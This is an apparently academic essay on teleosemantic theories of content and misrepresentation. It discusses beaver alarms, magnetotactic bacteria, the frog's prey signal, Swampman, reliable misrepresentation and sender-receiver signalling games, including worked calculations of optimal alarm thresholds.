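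Strict indication is too demanding for alarms. A splash that is true one time in 20 would never have strictly indicated danger, so selection couldn't have preserved it for doing so. Background conditions that excluded logs would solve this problem for Dretske's theory, but they would be as hard to specify as the causal theory's favourable situations. Millikan's theory doesn't need them, because it only requires that the signal matched its condition often enough for the response to be beneficial overall.

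In response to a puzzle about magnetic bacteria, Dretske also held for a time that a state has a definite content only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This would have excluded the nerve endings in the cornea, which respond to cold without training. He later seems to have dropped this as a requirement on content in general.

In Neander's theory of perception, a signal's content depends on the function of the system that produces it. A sensory system has what she calls a *response function* if selection favoured it for entering a state R in response to a condition C. R then has the content that C is present. On this theory, if selection favoured the nerve endings in the cornea for firing in response to cooling, their firing has the content that the cornea is cooling.

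But the endings respond to cooling only because cold opens channels in their membranes, so selection must have favoured responding to open channels as well. Neander adds a clause for such cases. If a system responds to one thing as a means of responding to another, and not the other way round, the content is the more distant one. The endings respond to open channels as a means of responding to cooling, so on this reading menthol does make them misrepresent. Critics have questioned whether the clause is consistent with the rest of her theory. The theory also requires perceptual content to involve properties that can cause the perceptual state, which is awkward if, as Todd Ganson argues, vision sometimes estimates distance from cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it.

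Millikan's theory may give a different answer for the cornea, because on that theory the content depends on why producing tears helped. If tears helped by replacing moisture that was evaporating, the content of the firing would be closer to "the eye is drying". On both theories, the firing is false when menthol causes it in still, humid air. But if a cold wet cloth on the eye caused it, the firing would be false on Millikan's theory and true on the other, because the eye would be cooling without drying.

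Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics*, from 2018, drops the division between producers and consumers, which can be hard to draw in a densely connected brain. It starts with outcomes that a system achieves. An outcome is a *task function* if it is robust and some process has stabilised it. It is *robust* if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant's flower closing isn't robust if only changes in temperature trigger it, but it just qualifies if changes in light do too. The process that *stabilised* the outcome can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the survival of the system itself.

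We appeal to content to explain how the system performs such a task. Its internal parts may have relations to the world that it can exploit. One kind is correlational information, which doesn't set a standard of correctness on its own. Another is structural correspondence, where relations between the parts match relations between things outside. For example, a rat could use cells to plan a route home if the links between the cells matched the paths between places. When such a relation helps explain the rat's success, the cells represent the layout, and they misrepresent it if someone moves a wall. Some critics think these requirements are so weak that systems that represent nothing can meet them. The plant shows why they might worry, although robustness is only one of the requirements it would have to meet.

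### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past. Swampman, the chance duplicate of Donald Davidson, has no past when he first appears, so on these theories he has no thoughts that could be true or false.

Some defenders of teleosemantics accept this and try to explain why it sounds so wrong. Neander points out that in the real world, anything as intricate as an eye is a product of selection or design. We have learned to infer a function from such intricacy, and we still do so in an imaginary case where the basis for the inference is missing. Millikan and Neander add that intuitions aren't a reliable guide to what things are. Someone in 1700 could easily have imagined water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. If having content is a matter of having a certain history, it is likewise impossible for Swampman to have true beliefs, even though Swampman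 himself is possible.

Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature with thoughts but no history would not refute it. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up too much. If content could exist without selection, it is hard to see how content could simply be a matter of selection.

Consciousness makes the verdict harder to accept. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on what is happening inside them. If so, Swampman would have sensations. If he had a sensation of red, it would presumably seem to him that something was red, and that impression would be right or wrong. Dretske denies that consciousness depends only on what is happening inside someone. Neander and Papineau instead deny that a conscious being must have states with content.

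It is hard to believe that Swampman thinks nothing while he is talking to us, but much easier to believe that the first signals from his corneal nerve endings are neither right nor wrong about the temperature. The argument about neural signals could therefore hold even if human thought needed a different theory.

Shea's theory makes the loss temporary. Learning and survival can stabilise outcomes within a single lifetime, so Swampman begins to acquire contents as soon as he interacts with the world. He reaches for a cup, misses and corrects himself. Before long, the states that guide his hand do so because they matched the positions of cups earlier. Until then there were no past successes for their content to explain, so it is less strange that they had no content. This reply works best for states that he uses constantly, and less well for his apparent memory of a childhood holiday, which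 may never guide anything he does.

### Standards without a past

Buckner's theory is *forward-looking* because it uses a state's future, rather than its past, to determine what the state is about. A state is about whatever error correction tends to make it indicate better. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past separated the two. But children reliably learn the difference, so Buckner thinks her state was already about cats and was mistaken about the tiger.

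The theory makes predictions about behaviour. In an experiment by Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber, ravens learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding. Later, the ravens hid their own food while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven. They guarded their food as they did when another raven was in view, although they couldn't see anyone's eyes. Buckner concludes that they represented being seen, and not just the direction of a visible gaze, because they could connect a new cue to the same internal state.

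Two features of Buckner's theory make it hard to attribute forward-looking content to Swampman from the start, even though he would revise his states just as Davidson would have. First, Buckner's full definition refers to *properly functioning* learning. If that means learning that works as selection shaped it to, Swampman's learning has no proper way to function, because selection didn't shape it. Second, the theory covers only contents that learners build out of simpler ones, and Swampman has had neither the evolution nor the basic learning that would supply the simpler ones.

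Schroeder's and Nanay's theories don't appeal to history at all. On Schroeder's theory, a state has the function of matching a condition if some mechanism would change the state when the two didn't match. On Nanay's, a state that guides action represents a condition if carrying information about that condition would add to the animal's fitness. Swampman appears to pass both tests immediately. Hundertmark's dilemma concerns the word "would" in these theories.

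Suppose first that we hold the animal's actual body and surroundings fixed. In a completely dark room, nothing would correct a visual state that didn't match the room, so on Schroeder's theory someone who hallucinated a cat there would be hallucinating nothing in particular. On Nanay's theory, an animal's states would have no content if it lived in a sheltered breeding programme where nothing it did could affect how many offspring it had. Nanay uses such states to distinguish actions from mere movements, so the animal would never act.

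The alternative is to ask what would happen in standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. Similarly, a visual system in the dark may still be one that would correct its states in standard conditions, which have to include light, healthy eyes and an intact nerve from the eyes to the brain. Hundertmark thinks these conditions most plausibly count as standard because they are the ones in which the system works as designed. In biology "designed" refers to selection, so the theory would still depend on history.

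He allows that someone might find another answer. He thinks the most promising is to follow Gualtiero Piccinini and let content depend on what parts of a certain type do, rather than on what this particular part would do. One animal's parts can then be defective. But this doesn't obviously help Swampman. He is the only one of his type unless we class him with human beings, and he isn't human by descent. So a theory that drops history may still not give Swampman's states content, which is what made dropping history attractive.

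### The first consumer

Millikan's theory needs a consumer, something further along that uses a state to guide behaviour. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that by relying on a consumer, teleosemantics assumes what it ought to explain, namely how there came to be any representations at all. Wu accepts that natural selection itself involves no representation, and doesn't dispute that teleosemantics can explain why a representation has one content and not another. But selection can give a state content only if a consumer already uses it, and Wu thinks a system organised in that way already represents things. Calling the arrangement innate only moves the question back to the animal's ancestors. Wu compares this to explaining how the first replicator appeared by pointing to genetic replication.

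The charge fails if we can describe, without mentioning content, how the first consumer arose, and this seems possible for the beaver. Suppose early beavers hit the water by accident as they fled predators. The noise startled other beavers, and some dived. Because noise and danger tended to occur together, the divers survived more often, and their offspring inherited the tendency to dive. Later, beavers that slapped the water harder saved more of their relatives, so slapping spread too.

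This history may not be what actually happened, but it contains only noises, movements, correlations and rates of survival. Calling the later beavers consumers means that they dive at the sound because doing so saved their ancestors. The splash that startled the first beaver was neither true nor false. Splashes could have become true or false gradually, just as beavers evolved gradually, so there need not have been a first true splash.

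Wu anticipates an appeal to physical facts and replies that it doesn't explain why these states count as representations. In teleosemantics, the explanation is that being a representation just is having such a history and such a use, much as being water just is being H₂O. A critic can reject this identification, but needs a better reason than that consumers already use signals, because "use" here only means that the signal affects what consumers do.

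Wu's objection is stronger for the richer states Wu asks about, whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation and which typically support reasoning. A beaver that dives because of a log may never register that the alarm was false. A history of splashes and dives doesn't explain how any animal came to notice its own errors, and Buckner's theory of learning explains this only in part, because it starts from simpler contents. However, premise 3 doesn't require a signal's user to be able to detect the signal's errors. The volunteers' eyes in the menthol trial watered whether or not anything in their nervous systems registered that the air was still.

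## Which content a simple signal has

When a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting log, the splash is false because its content is "danger here, now". If its content were "something is moving on the water", the same splash would be true. So we can't call a signal false until we know its content. For the simplest signals, even people who agree that content comes from selection still disagree about what the content is.

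### Bacteria and a bar magnet

Dretske illustrated the difficulty with bacteria that live in mud on the sea floor and die in oxygen-rich water. Each contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line the cell up with the magnetic field around it. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's field slopes down into the ground, so a bacterium that swims towards magnetic north also swims down, to where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up towards it and die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and the bacteria's swim towards the bar magnet seemed to be an example.

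But whether it is a mistake depends on the content. The bacteria have erred if the pull of the magnetosomes means "oxygen-poor water that way", but not if it means "magnetic north that way", where north is the direction of the field around the cell, because that field does point towards the bar magnet. Selection doesn't seem to favour either reading. Earlier bacteria reached the mud by following the field, so whatever made it useful to detect the mud also made it useful to detect the field.

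The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* contrast two ways of deciding whether magnetosomes signal north or the direction away from oxygen. A theory based on causes supports north, because oxygen has no effect on which way the magnetosomes point. On Millikan's theory, content depends on what the magnetosomes do for the bacterium, which is to get it away from oxygen. Knowing where north is would otherwise be no use to it. On her theory, the bacteria above the mud have made a fatal error.

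Biologists may also be wrong about what the steering is for. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports on a northern species, nicknamed "barbell", that swims away from the pole it was expected to swim toward. If magnetic steering doesn't lead such bacteria to low oxygen, "oxygen-poor water that way" is the wrong content for their signal on any theory. More research could settle what the steering is for, but Dretske's puzzle would remain even if we had a complete history of every bacterium's ancestors.

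The same puzzle arises for human vision, so it would remain even if bacteria represented nothing and the field simply turned the cell as it turns a compass needle. When you see a chair across a room, the chair reflects light, the light causes firing in your retina, and your visual state carries information about all of these. Yet you must represent the chair and not the light, or you wouldn't walk over and sit down.

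Giving an animal a second way to detect the same thing doesn't solve this problem. If the bacteria could also find the mud by its darkness, their state might still mean "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required, for a time, that the animal be able to learn new ways of detecting a thing, because the list of nearby causes would then never be complete. Neander answered that we detect the chair by detecting the light, and not the reverse. That works for the chair, but it doesn't show that the bacteria's state means "oxygen-poor water" rather than "north", because the lack of oxygen isn't one of the causes that turn the cell and only tends to lie in the same direction.

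### What the frog's eye sends to its brain

Philosophers have argued most about the frog, because of an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded impulses from single fibres in the optic nerve. They placed a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye and used magnets to move small objects across the hemisphere's inner surface.

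"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" describes four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to small dark objects with curved outlines, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fibres that respond to small dark objects, called convexity detectors, were the most surprising. Each covers a small patch of the frog's view. When the patch was about 7 degrees across, a dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response if it entered edge first but a good response if it entered corner first. The response was strongest to an object about half as wide as the patch, and it continued if the object stopped inside the patch.

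In another test, they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre didn't respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But they also gave a rule that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most, which here is something like a small, dark, moving object. The nickname is based instead on the frog's need for vision to catch food and escape predators. The 1959 paper therefore already contains two of the contents that philosophers would later argue over.

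We can't choose between them using the recordings, which show what excites the fibres in a frog that is lying still but not how a hunting frog uses the signal. The philosophical debate is about whatever state in the frog's visual system makes it snap, which people usually call the prey signal.

### A pellet flicked past a frog

According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but almost any small moving object can fool it. Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet the size of a fly past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. Then the person flicks a pellet of dried meat past it, and it snaps again. The verdict on each signal depends on its content:

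| Content of the prey signal | Lead pellet | Meat pellet |
|---|---|---|
| "Frog food there, now" | False | True |
| "Small, dark, moving thing there, now" | True | True |
| "Small, dark, moving frog food there, now" | False | True |
| "Fly there, now" | False | False |
| "Snap there, now" | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

Millikan answers that the signal's content is "frog food". The prey-catching system uses the signal, and the system's function is to feed the frog. It fed earlier frogs when there was food at the place and time of the signal. Other food helped them as much as flies did, but small, dark, moving things that weren't food didn't help them. A frog can't see that something is nutritious, but Millikan denies that a signal can represent only the properties that cause it. She asks how a tortoise could ever think "chow this way" if signals were limited to those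 properties.

Neander objected that this reasoning yields far too much content. Snapping at an infected fly, or at a healthy one with a crow standing nearby, didn't help earlier frogs either, so by this reasoning the signal should mean "food that is not infected, with no crow around". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of matching such a condition only if something at the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. But the light from a small dark object carries information about food because most such objects in a pond are edible. If most of them are also free of infection, the light carries information about healthy food too.

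Neander's own answer is "small, dark, moving thing". Selection can favour a visual system for responding to a property only if the system does respond to it, and the frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value. She also argued that this content fits vision science, according to which the brain represents the surface features of things before it represents whatever makes them useful. The drawback is that the frog's vision makes no mistake about the lead pellet. It can still misrepresent, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

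Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu supports Neander's side. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here". But the kimu would run towards a red flag planted among the snorf, and they may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the result. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. It is a better reason, but it is hard to see how it could be the kimu's reason if they can't recognise a snorf.

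### Properties that occur together

Jerry Fodor sharpened the problem by imagining a pond where all the flies, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving. A frog there does equally well by snapping at flies or at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the job of its visual system either way, and Fodor argued that if the content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog. This problem differs from that of near and distant causes, which are links in a chain, because being dark, being in motion and being a fly are all properties of the same object at the same moment.

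It is still hard to say whether the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving things or food, even though real ponds contain specks that aren't flies. Neander gives the example of a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelopes took up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture was better. This improved their health and so their chances of breeding. Each step helps to explain why the trait spread, so each is a candidate for its function. Similarly, the frog's visual system spread both because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this got the frog fed.

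Two other proposals are meant to accommodate this. Nicholas Agar includes all the relevant properties in the content, which gives "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together so often. Things in the pond that are dark, mobile and nutritious have all three properties because they are flies, so the signal means something like "fly there". On that view, the signal is false even when the frog is responding to the meat.

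Each of these theories gives the signal one definite content, so Fodor was wrong if he thought that an appeal to selection could never do so. But the theories give it different contents, and we can't tell which theory is right by watching frogs snap at pellets, because they all predict the snap.

### Reports and orders

The prey signal may be an instruction rather than a report, as the last row of the table suggests. A person's belief that there is food in the fridge can lead to eating, shopping or nothing, depending on what else the person believes and wants. The frog's signal seems to lead fairly directly to a snap. If nothing in the frog weighs the signal against other considerations, "snap there, now" describes its role at least as well as any statement about flies.

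Millikan thinks that such signals are descriptive and directive at once. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle books with a head at each end. The descriptive half of the frog's prey signal is that there is food at a certain place, and the directive half is to send the tongue there. Snapping feeds the frog only if the food is there and the tongue goes to that place. When the frog hits the lead pellet, the descriptive half is false, but the frog has carried out the directive half.

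If the prey signal were purely an order, nothing in the frog would have been false when it swallowed the lead, although the order would have been a bad one to follow. But an order to snap at a particular place is useful only if there is food there. It is therefore hard to explain how the order helped earlier frogs without mentioning the presence of food, which is the same condition that would make a report correct.

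### Who receives the signal?

Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, gives two conditions a receiver must meet before the signals it gets can mean anything. It must be *competent*, meaning it can use the signals to get rewards from its environment, and it must have some *flexibility* in how it responds to them.

A frog can be competent in this sense, since it uses what it sees to get food. But the immediate surroundings of a neuron in the frog's brain are other cells, and the neuron's response to a given input depends on currents across its membrane. Cao concludes that signalling between single neurons is at best weakly semantic. A neuron's firing may carry much correlational information about the outside world, but genuine representation of that world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism, and any particular set of neurons contributes only a little to that representation.

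If Cao is right, we should look for truth and falsehood in what the whole frog gets from many fibres, rather than in the impulses of one. The frog's optic nerve has about half a million fibres, which cover heavily overlapping patches of the view. A fibre that fired by accident would be like a wrong letter in a sentence, which might help to make the sentence false without being false itself.

The competence condition seems too strong if it applies to each cell separately. A single heart muscle cell can't move blood round the body, but it still has the function of contracting, because of what hearts made of such cells did for earlier animals. Selection could likewise favour a neuron's way of responding because the animal as a whole got the reward. Requiring flexibility is easier to defend, because if a receiver can respond in only one way, it is hard to say how sending it a signal differs from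 pushing it.

The argument at the start of this report is compatible with Cao's conclusion about the frog, because neural signals needn't come from single cells. The nerve endings in the cornea are a harder case for the argument, because the tear reflex may be too inflexible to count as a receiver on Cao's conditions, although it qualifies as a consumer on Millikan's theory.

### Determinate enough

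*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. One of its examples is a group of dragonfly neurons, called TSDNs, that respond to small targets. People may disagree about whether their activity represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but they are reluctant to accept that it represents all of these.

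In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini argues that a basic neural signal needs a content only "determinate enough for the system's purposes". On this account, the brain builds a model of the body and its surroundings, uses it to guide behaviour and corrects it with feedback from the results. States of this model have accuracy conditions, but Piccinini doesn't claim that they have the full truth conditions of a human belief, which can distinguish between flies and frog food. He treats having full truth conditions as a further achievement that needs its own explanation.

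The frog has to tell things worth snapping at from waving grass. If it never does anything that depends on the difference between a fly, a piece of food and a dark speck, there may be no fact about which of these its signal represents. If it spat out lead pellets and learned to avoid them, the feedback would give its signal a more definite content. Daniel Dennett thinks this indeterminacy is harmless. Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it needn't spread to human beliefs.

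The comparison with vagueness suggests a way to keep the words "true" and "false". There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but someone 2 metres tall is tall wherever we draw a reasonable line. Similarly, we can call a signal true if it is true on every reasonable reading, false if it is false on every reasonable reading, and neither if the readings disagree. Take the four descriptive contents in the table:

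- If a fly passes and the frog's signal occurs, the signal is true on all four.
- If a damaged frog's signal occurs when a large hand approaches, it is false on all four.
- If a lead pellet passes, the readings disagree, so there is no verdict.

Menthol on the eye in still, humid air causes firing that is false on both Millikan's theory and Neander's, so it is a clearer case than the lead pellet. A signal can therefore be false even though its content isn't fully settled. But in some of the cases that philosophers find most interesting, including Dretske's bacteria, we can't say whether the signal is true or false.

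### Wrong in the same way every time

Angela Mendelovici raises a different kind of doubt. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, starts from the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Ripe tomatoes would still look red to us, and they would do so every time, so our experience of them would be wrong in the same way every time. She calls this *reliable misrepresentation*. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, defines it more exactly. A representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism if and only if

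(i) R represents P,

(ii) whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false, and

(iii) these attributions reliably occur when some particular type of condition is present.

Mendelovici objects that, under teleosemantics, a useful representation can be wrong every time only for a while. Suppose a state represents P because it helped an animal's ancestors by matching P. Then P disappears from the environment, and a different property, Q, starts to cause the state. The state is now wrong every time. But if its match with Q is useful, selection will begin to preserve it for that reason. After enough generations, it will represent Q and be right every time. So teleosemantics rules out what she calls *clean* cases, in which a representation is always wrong but remains useful and stable across generations. She thinks colour experience could be such a case, and that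 a theory of content shouldn't rule this out in advance.

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga defends the theory by showing how much systematic error it allows. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that respond to rushing air and make them run. Most of these alarms are probably false, like most of the beavers' splashes. Mendelovici's original definition of reliable misrepresentation required only that "most or all" attributions be false, and she changed this to "all" in response to the cockroach example.

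Artiga also cites the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it than when small ones do. The illusion doesn't meet the revised definition, because the state that makes the circle look a certain size is wrong in this arrangement but right when a circle really is that size.

A better example is a toad that grows up in a laboratory, where the only moving dark things it sees are nutritious pellets. Artiga says it will misrepresent them all its life, which is true if the content of its prey signal is "fly". But if the content is "food", as Millikan holds for the frog, the toad always represents the pellets correctly. So whether this is a case of reliable misrepresentation depends on the dispute about the frog.

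Artiga accepts that teleosemantics rules out Mendelovici's clean cases, but doesn't see this as a fault. The theory says that a state represents whatever explains why selection favoured it, so anyone who asks for a state that represents P but was favoured because of Q is asking for the theory to be false. This describes the disagreement fairly, but doesn't show that the theory is true.

Mendelovici adds that teleosemantics makes it too easy to prove that colours exist. If the theory is right about our experiences of red, and those experiences have been successful, then some things must have been red. Artiga replies that scientists reason this way all the time. For example, some psychologists think that humans evolved to fear spiders. Their critics point out that only about 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, so the fear may have brought little advantage. Both sides assume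 that if humans evolved a mechanism for fearing poisonous spiders, there must have been enough of them in the past to make the fear useful.

The reply works better for spiders than for colours. A defender of teleosemantics can say that experiences of red represent whatever feature of surfaces made those experiences useful, such as the way ripe fruit reflects light. Someone who doubts that colours exist will object that this isn't the property tomatoes *seem* to have. But that objection relies on our knowing from experience how tomatoes look, and nobody knows in a comparable way what a frog's optic nerve represents.

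A simple signal in an animal can be wrong every time for a lifetime, but not indefinitely over generations. The fuel gauge with swapped wires can be wrong forever because its specification doesn't change with its driver's habits. An animal's signals have no specification apart from what helped its ancestors. If a signal keeps helping animals by matching a new condition, that condition eventually becomes the one it is supposed to match.

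## Whether selection for success favours true signals

On these theories, selection gives a signal its content but doesn't necessarily make it true. Millikan's beavers would go on diving even if 19 splashes in 20 were false alarms. Critics of teleosemantics conclude that evolution favours success and that truth is at best a by-product. Working out which initially meaningless signals selection would keep helps show how far success can diverge from truth.

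### A code that nobody agreed on

In 1775, lanterns in a Boston church tower were to show which way British troops were coming: one if by land, two if by sea. The philosopher David Lewis set out from cases like this in his 1969 book *Convention*, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. W. V. Quine had attacked the idea that words get their meanings by convention, and Lewis wanted to defend it. His model is now called a *sender–receiver game*:

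1. Chance picks a *state* of the world.
2. The sender observes the state and produces a *signal*.
3. The receiver observes only the signal and performs an *act*.
4. Both get a *payoff*, which depends on how well the act suits the state.

In the simplest version there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players get 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Two arrangements succeed every time, the lantern code and its mirror image, in which one lantern is used for the sea. Lewis called each a *signalling system*. Each is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone. Nothing about the lanterns favours one code over the other.

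Lewis's players choose rationally. Brian Skyrms replaced their choices with natural selection or simple learning, so that the model also applies to bacteria. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses a standard equation for how the share p(A) of a population that follows strategy A changes over time:

dp(A)/dt = p(A) · [U(A) − U]

Here U(A) stands for what users of strategy A earn on average, and U for the average earnings of everyone in the population. Suppose that a share y of senders and a share x of receivers use the mirror code, and the rest use the original. A receiver with the mirror code succeeds with probability y, and a receiver with the original code succeeds with probability 1 − y. Putting these into the equation gives

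dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

and, for the senders, dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1). So if more than half the senders use the mirror code, it spreads among receivers, and the other way round. Whenever x + y starts above 1, the whole population ends up with the mirror code. Whenever it starts below 1, everyone ends up with the original. Only a perfectly balanced population fails to settle on a code, and the slightest disturbance will tip it towards one.

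Learning can do the same within one pair of individuals. In another of Skyrms's models, the sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Each draws a ball to decide what to do. After a success, each adds an extra ball of the colour it drew to the urn it drew from. Neither plans or knows what the other is doing, yet in the simplest game this process provably leads to a signalling system with probability 1.

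The result is less certain when one state is much more common than the other. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that simulated populations then often end up *pooling*: senders produce the same signal in every state and receivers ignore it. Responding to a signal has to bring more success than always doing the same thing. This matters for alarms because predators are usually rare.

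### The best alarm is usually false

Suppose a predator is nearby on 5 per cent of occasions. Failing to flee from it costs 100 units, fleeing needlessly costs 1, and correct responses cost nothing. The sender, which could be another animal or the animal's own sensory system, doesn't observe the predator directly. It has a sensor whose readings, x, follow a bell curve centred on 0 when there is no predator and on 2 when there is one. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. (Psychologists call the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, d′, so here d′ = 2.)

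Because the curves overlap, the sender needs a threshold above which to sound the alarm. The *likelihood ratio* L(x) is the probability of a reading when there is a predator divided by its probability when there isn't. For these two curves,

L(x) = e^(2x − 2)

Fleeing is the better choice when the expected cost of staying is greater than the expected cost of fleeing:

100 · 0.05 · L(x) > 1 · 0.95, or L(x) > 0.19

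This corresponds to a reading above 1 + ½ ln 0.19, or about 0.17. So the best policy is to sound the alarm even at readings about five times more probable without a predator than with one.

Over 10,000 occasions, a predator is nearby on 500, and the alarm sounds on about 483 of them. It also sounds on about 4,110 of the other 9,500, so about 89 per cent of alarms occur with no predator nearby. The 17 or so missed predators lead to a loss of about 1,700 units and the needless escapes to a loss of about 4,110, for an average loss of about 0.58 units per occasion.

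A sender that minimised errors would sound the alarm only when a predator was more likely than not. That requires L(x) > 0.95/0.05 = 19, or a reading above about 2.47.

| | Best threshold | Fewest errors | Always flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators that set off the alarm | 97% | 32% | – |
| Predator-free occasions with an alarm | 43% | 0.7% | – |
| Alarms with no predator | 89% | 29% | – |
| Occasions with the wrong response | 41% | 4% | 95% |
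| Expected loss per occasion | 0.58 | 3.41 | 0.95 |

The alarm that makes the fewest errors leads to losses almost six times as large as those from the best alarm. A receiver would do better to flee whether or not it sounded, because the chance of a predator is 3.5 per cent even when the alarm is silent, and fleeing is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 101 (about 1 per cent). Selection would favour receivers that ignored the alarm, and it would stop being a signal.

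So selection for success does not favour the alarm that is most often true, but the best alarm still has to be related to predators. The probability of a predator is 5 per cent overall, about 10.5 per cent when the alarm sounds and about 0.3 per cent when it is silent. If the alarm were unrelated to predators, the probability would be 5 per cent either way, and a receiver could do no better than to always flee.

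### A measure on which alarms are never false

To call 89 per cent of the alarms false, we need to give the alarm the content "predator". Skyrms proposed a way of assigning contents to signals using only probabilities. On this proposal, the content of a signal M is a list with one entry for each state S:

log₂ [ P(S given M) / P(S) ]

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if the signal makes the state less probable. For the alarm, the entry for "predator" is log₂ (0.105/0.05), or about 1.07, and the entry for "no predator" is log₂ (0.895/0.95), or about −0.09. The alarm's content is therefore ⟨1.07, −0.09⟩.

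Neither number makes an alarm false when there is no predator. On Skyrms's account, a signal has content that can be true or false when it reduces the probability of some state to zero. The entry for that state becomes minus infinity, and the content is that one of the remaining states holds. But if an alarm ever sounds without a predator, the probability of "no predator", given an alarm, isn't zero. The content then doesn't exclude that state, so an alarm that occurs in it isn't false. And if the alarm never sounds without a predator, there are no false alarms to explain. This is the disjunction problem again, with probabilities in place of causes. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, objects that Skyrms's account leaves no room for misrepresentation.

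Skyrms does have a notion of *misinformation*, which occurs when a signal raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain. Every alarm without a predator is misinformation in this sense, but so are some signals that nobody would call false. Suppose there are three equally likely states and a sender produces the same signal only in the first two. When the first state obtains, the signal raises the probability of the second from a third to a half, so it counts as misinformation. Yet its content, "first or second", is true, although the sender hasn't indicated which of the two obtains.

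Birch's repair appeals to the information the signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. If the sender could see predators directly, such an equilibrium would exist, and the alarm would carry the information that there is a predator. With a noisy sensor there is no such equilibrium, so the repair needs an idealised version of the game. Skyrms and Barrett (2018), in *Propositional Content in Signals*, also argue that this kind of content emerges when signalling settles into a stable pattern.

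Probabilities alone also can't distinguish success from perfect failure. Skyrms notes that signals in the lantern game carry the same amount of information whether the receiver always performs the right act or always performs the wrong one. A receiver that always performs the wrong act is like a driver who trusts the fuel gauge with swapped wires.

### Content from payoffs

Shea and colleagues also give a signal's content as a list, but they list the probability of each state given the signal instead of Skyrms's logarithms. They add a second kind of content, *functional content*, which depends on why senders and receivers keep using a signal. A signal has functional content only if some selection process maintains the arrangement and the receiver responds to that signal differently from at least one other. When sender and receiver have the same payoffs and the receiver performs one act per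 signal, functional content is calculated as follows.

1. *Find the baseline.* This is the average payoff from the receiver's best policy without signals. In the alarm example it is −0.95, from always fleeing. Never fleeing would give −5.

2. *Compare each state with the baseline.* The receiver flees when the alarm sounds. If there is a predator, the payoff is 0, which is 0.95 above the baseline. If there isn't, the payoff is −1, which is below it. States that don't beat the baseline get an entry of zero.

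3. *Weight by probability.* The entry for "predator" is 0.105 · 0.95, or about 0.1.

4. *Divide by the total,* so that the entries add up to 1. The result is ⟨1, 0⟩.

The functional content of the alarm is therefore "predator", and 89 per cent of alarms are false. By the same reasoning, the content of silence is "no predator", which is false only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

This result doesn't depend on the exact frequency of predators in the example. If a predator is present with probability p, always fleeing has an average payoff of −(1 − p). The baseline must be at least that high, so a needless escape, with a payoff of −1, can never exceed it. False alarms therefore can't contribute to the content, however many there are, which is Millikan's point about the beavers in mathematical form.

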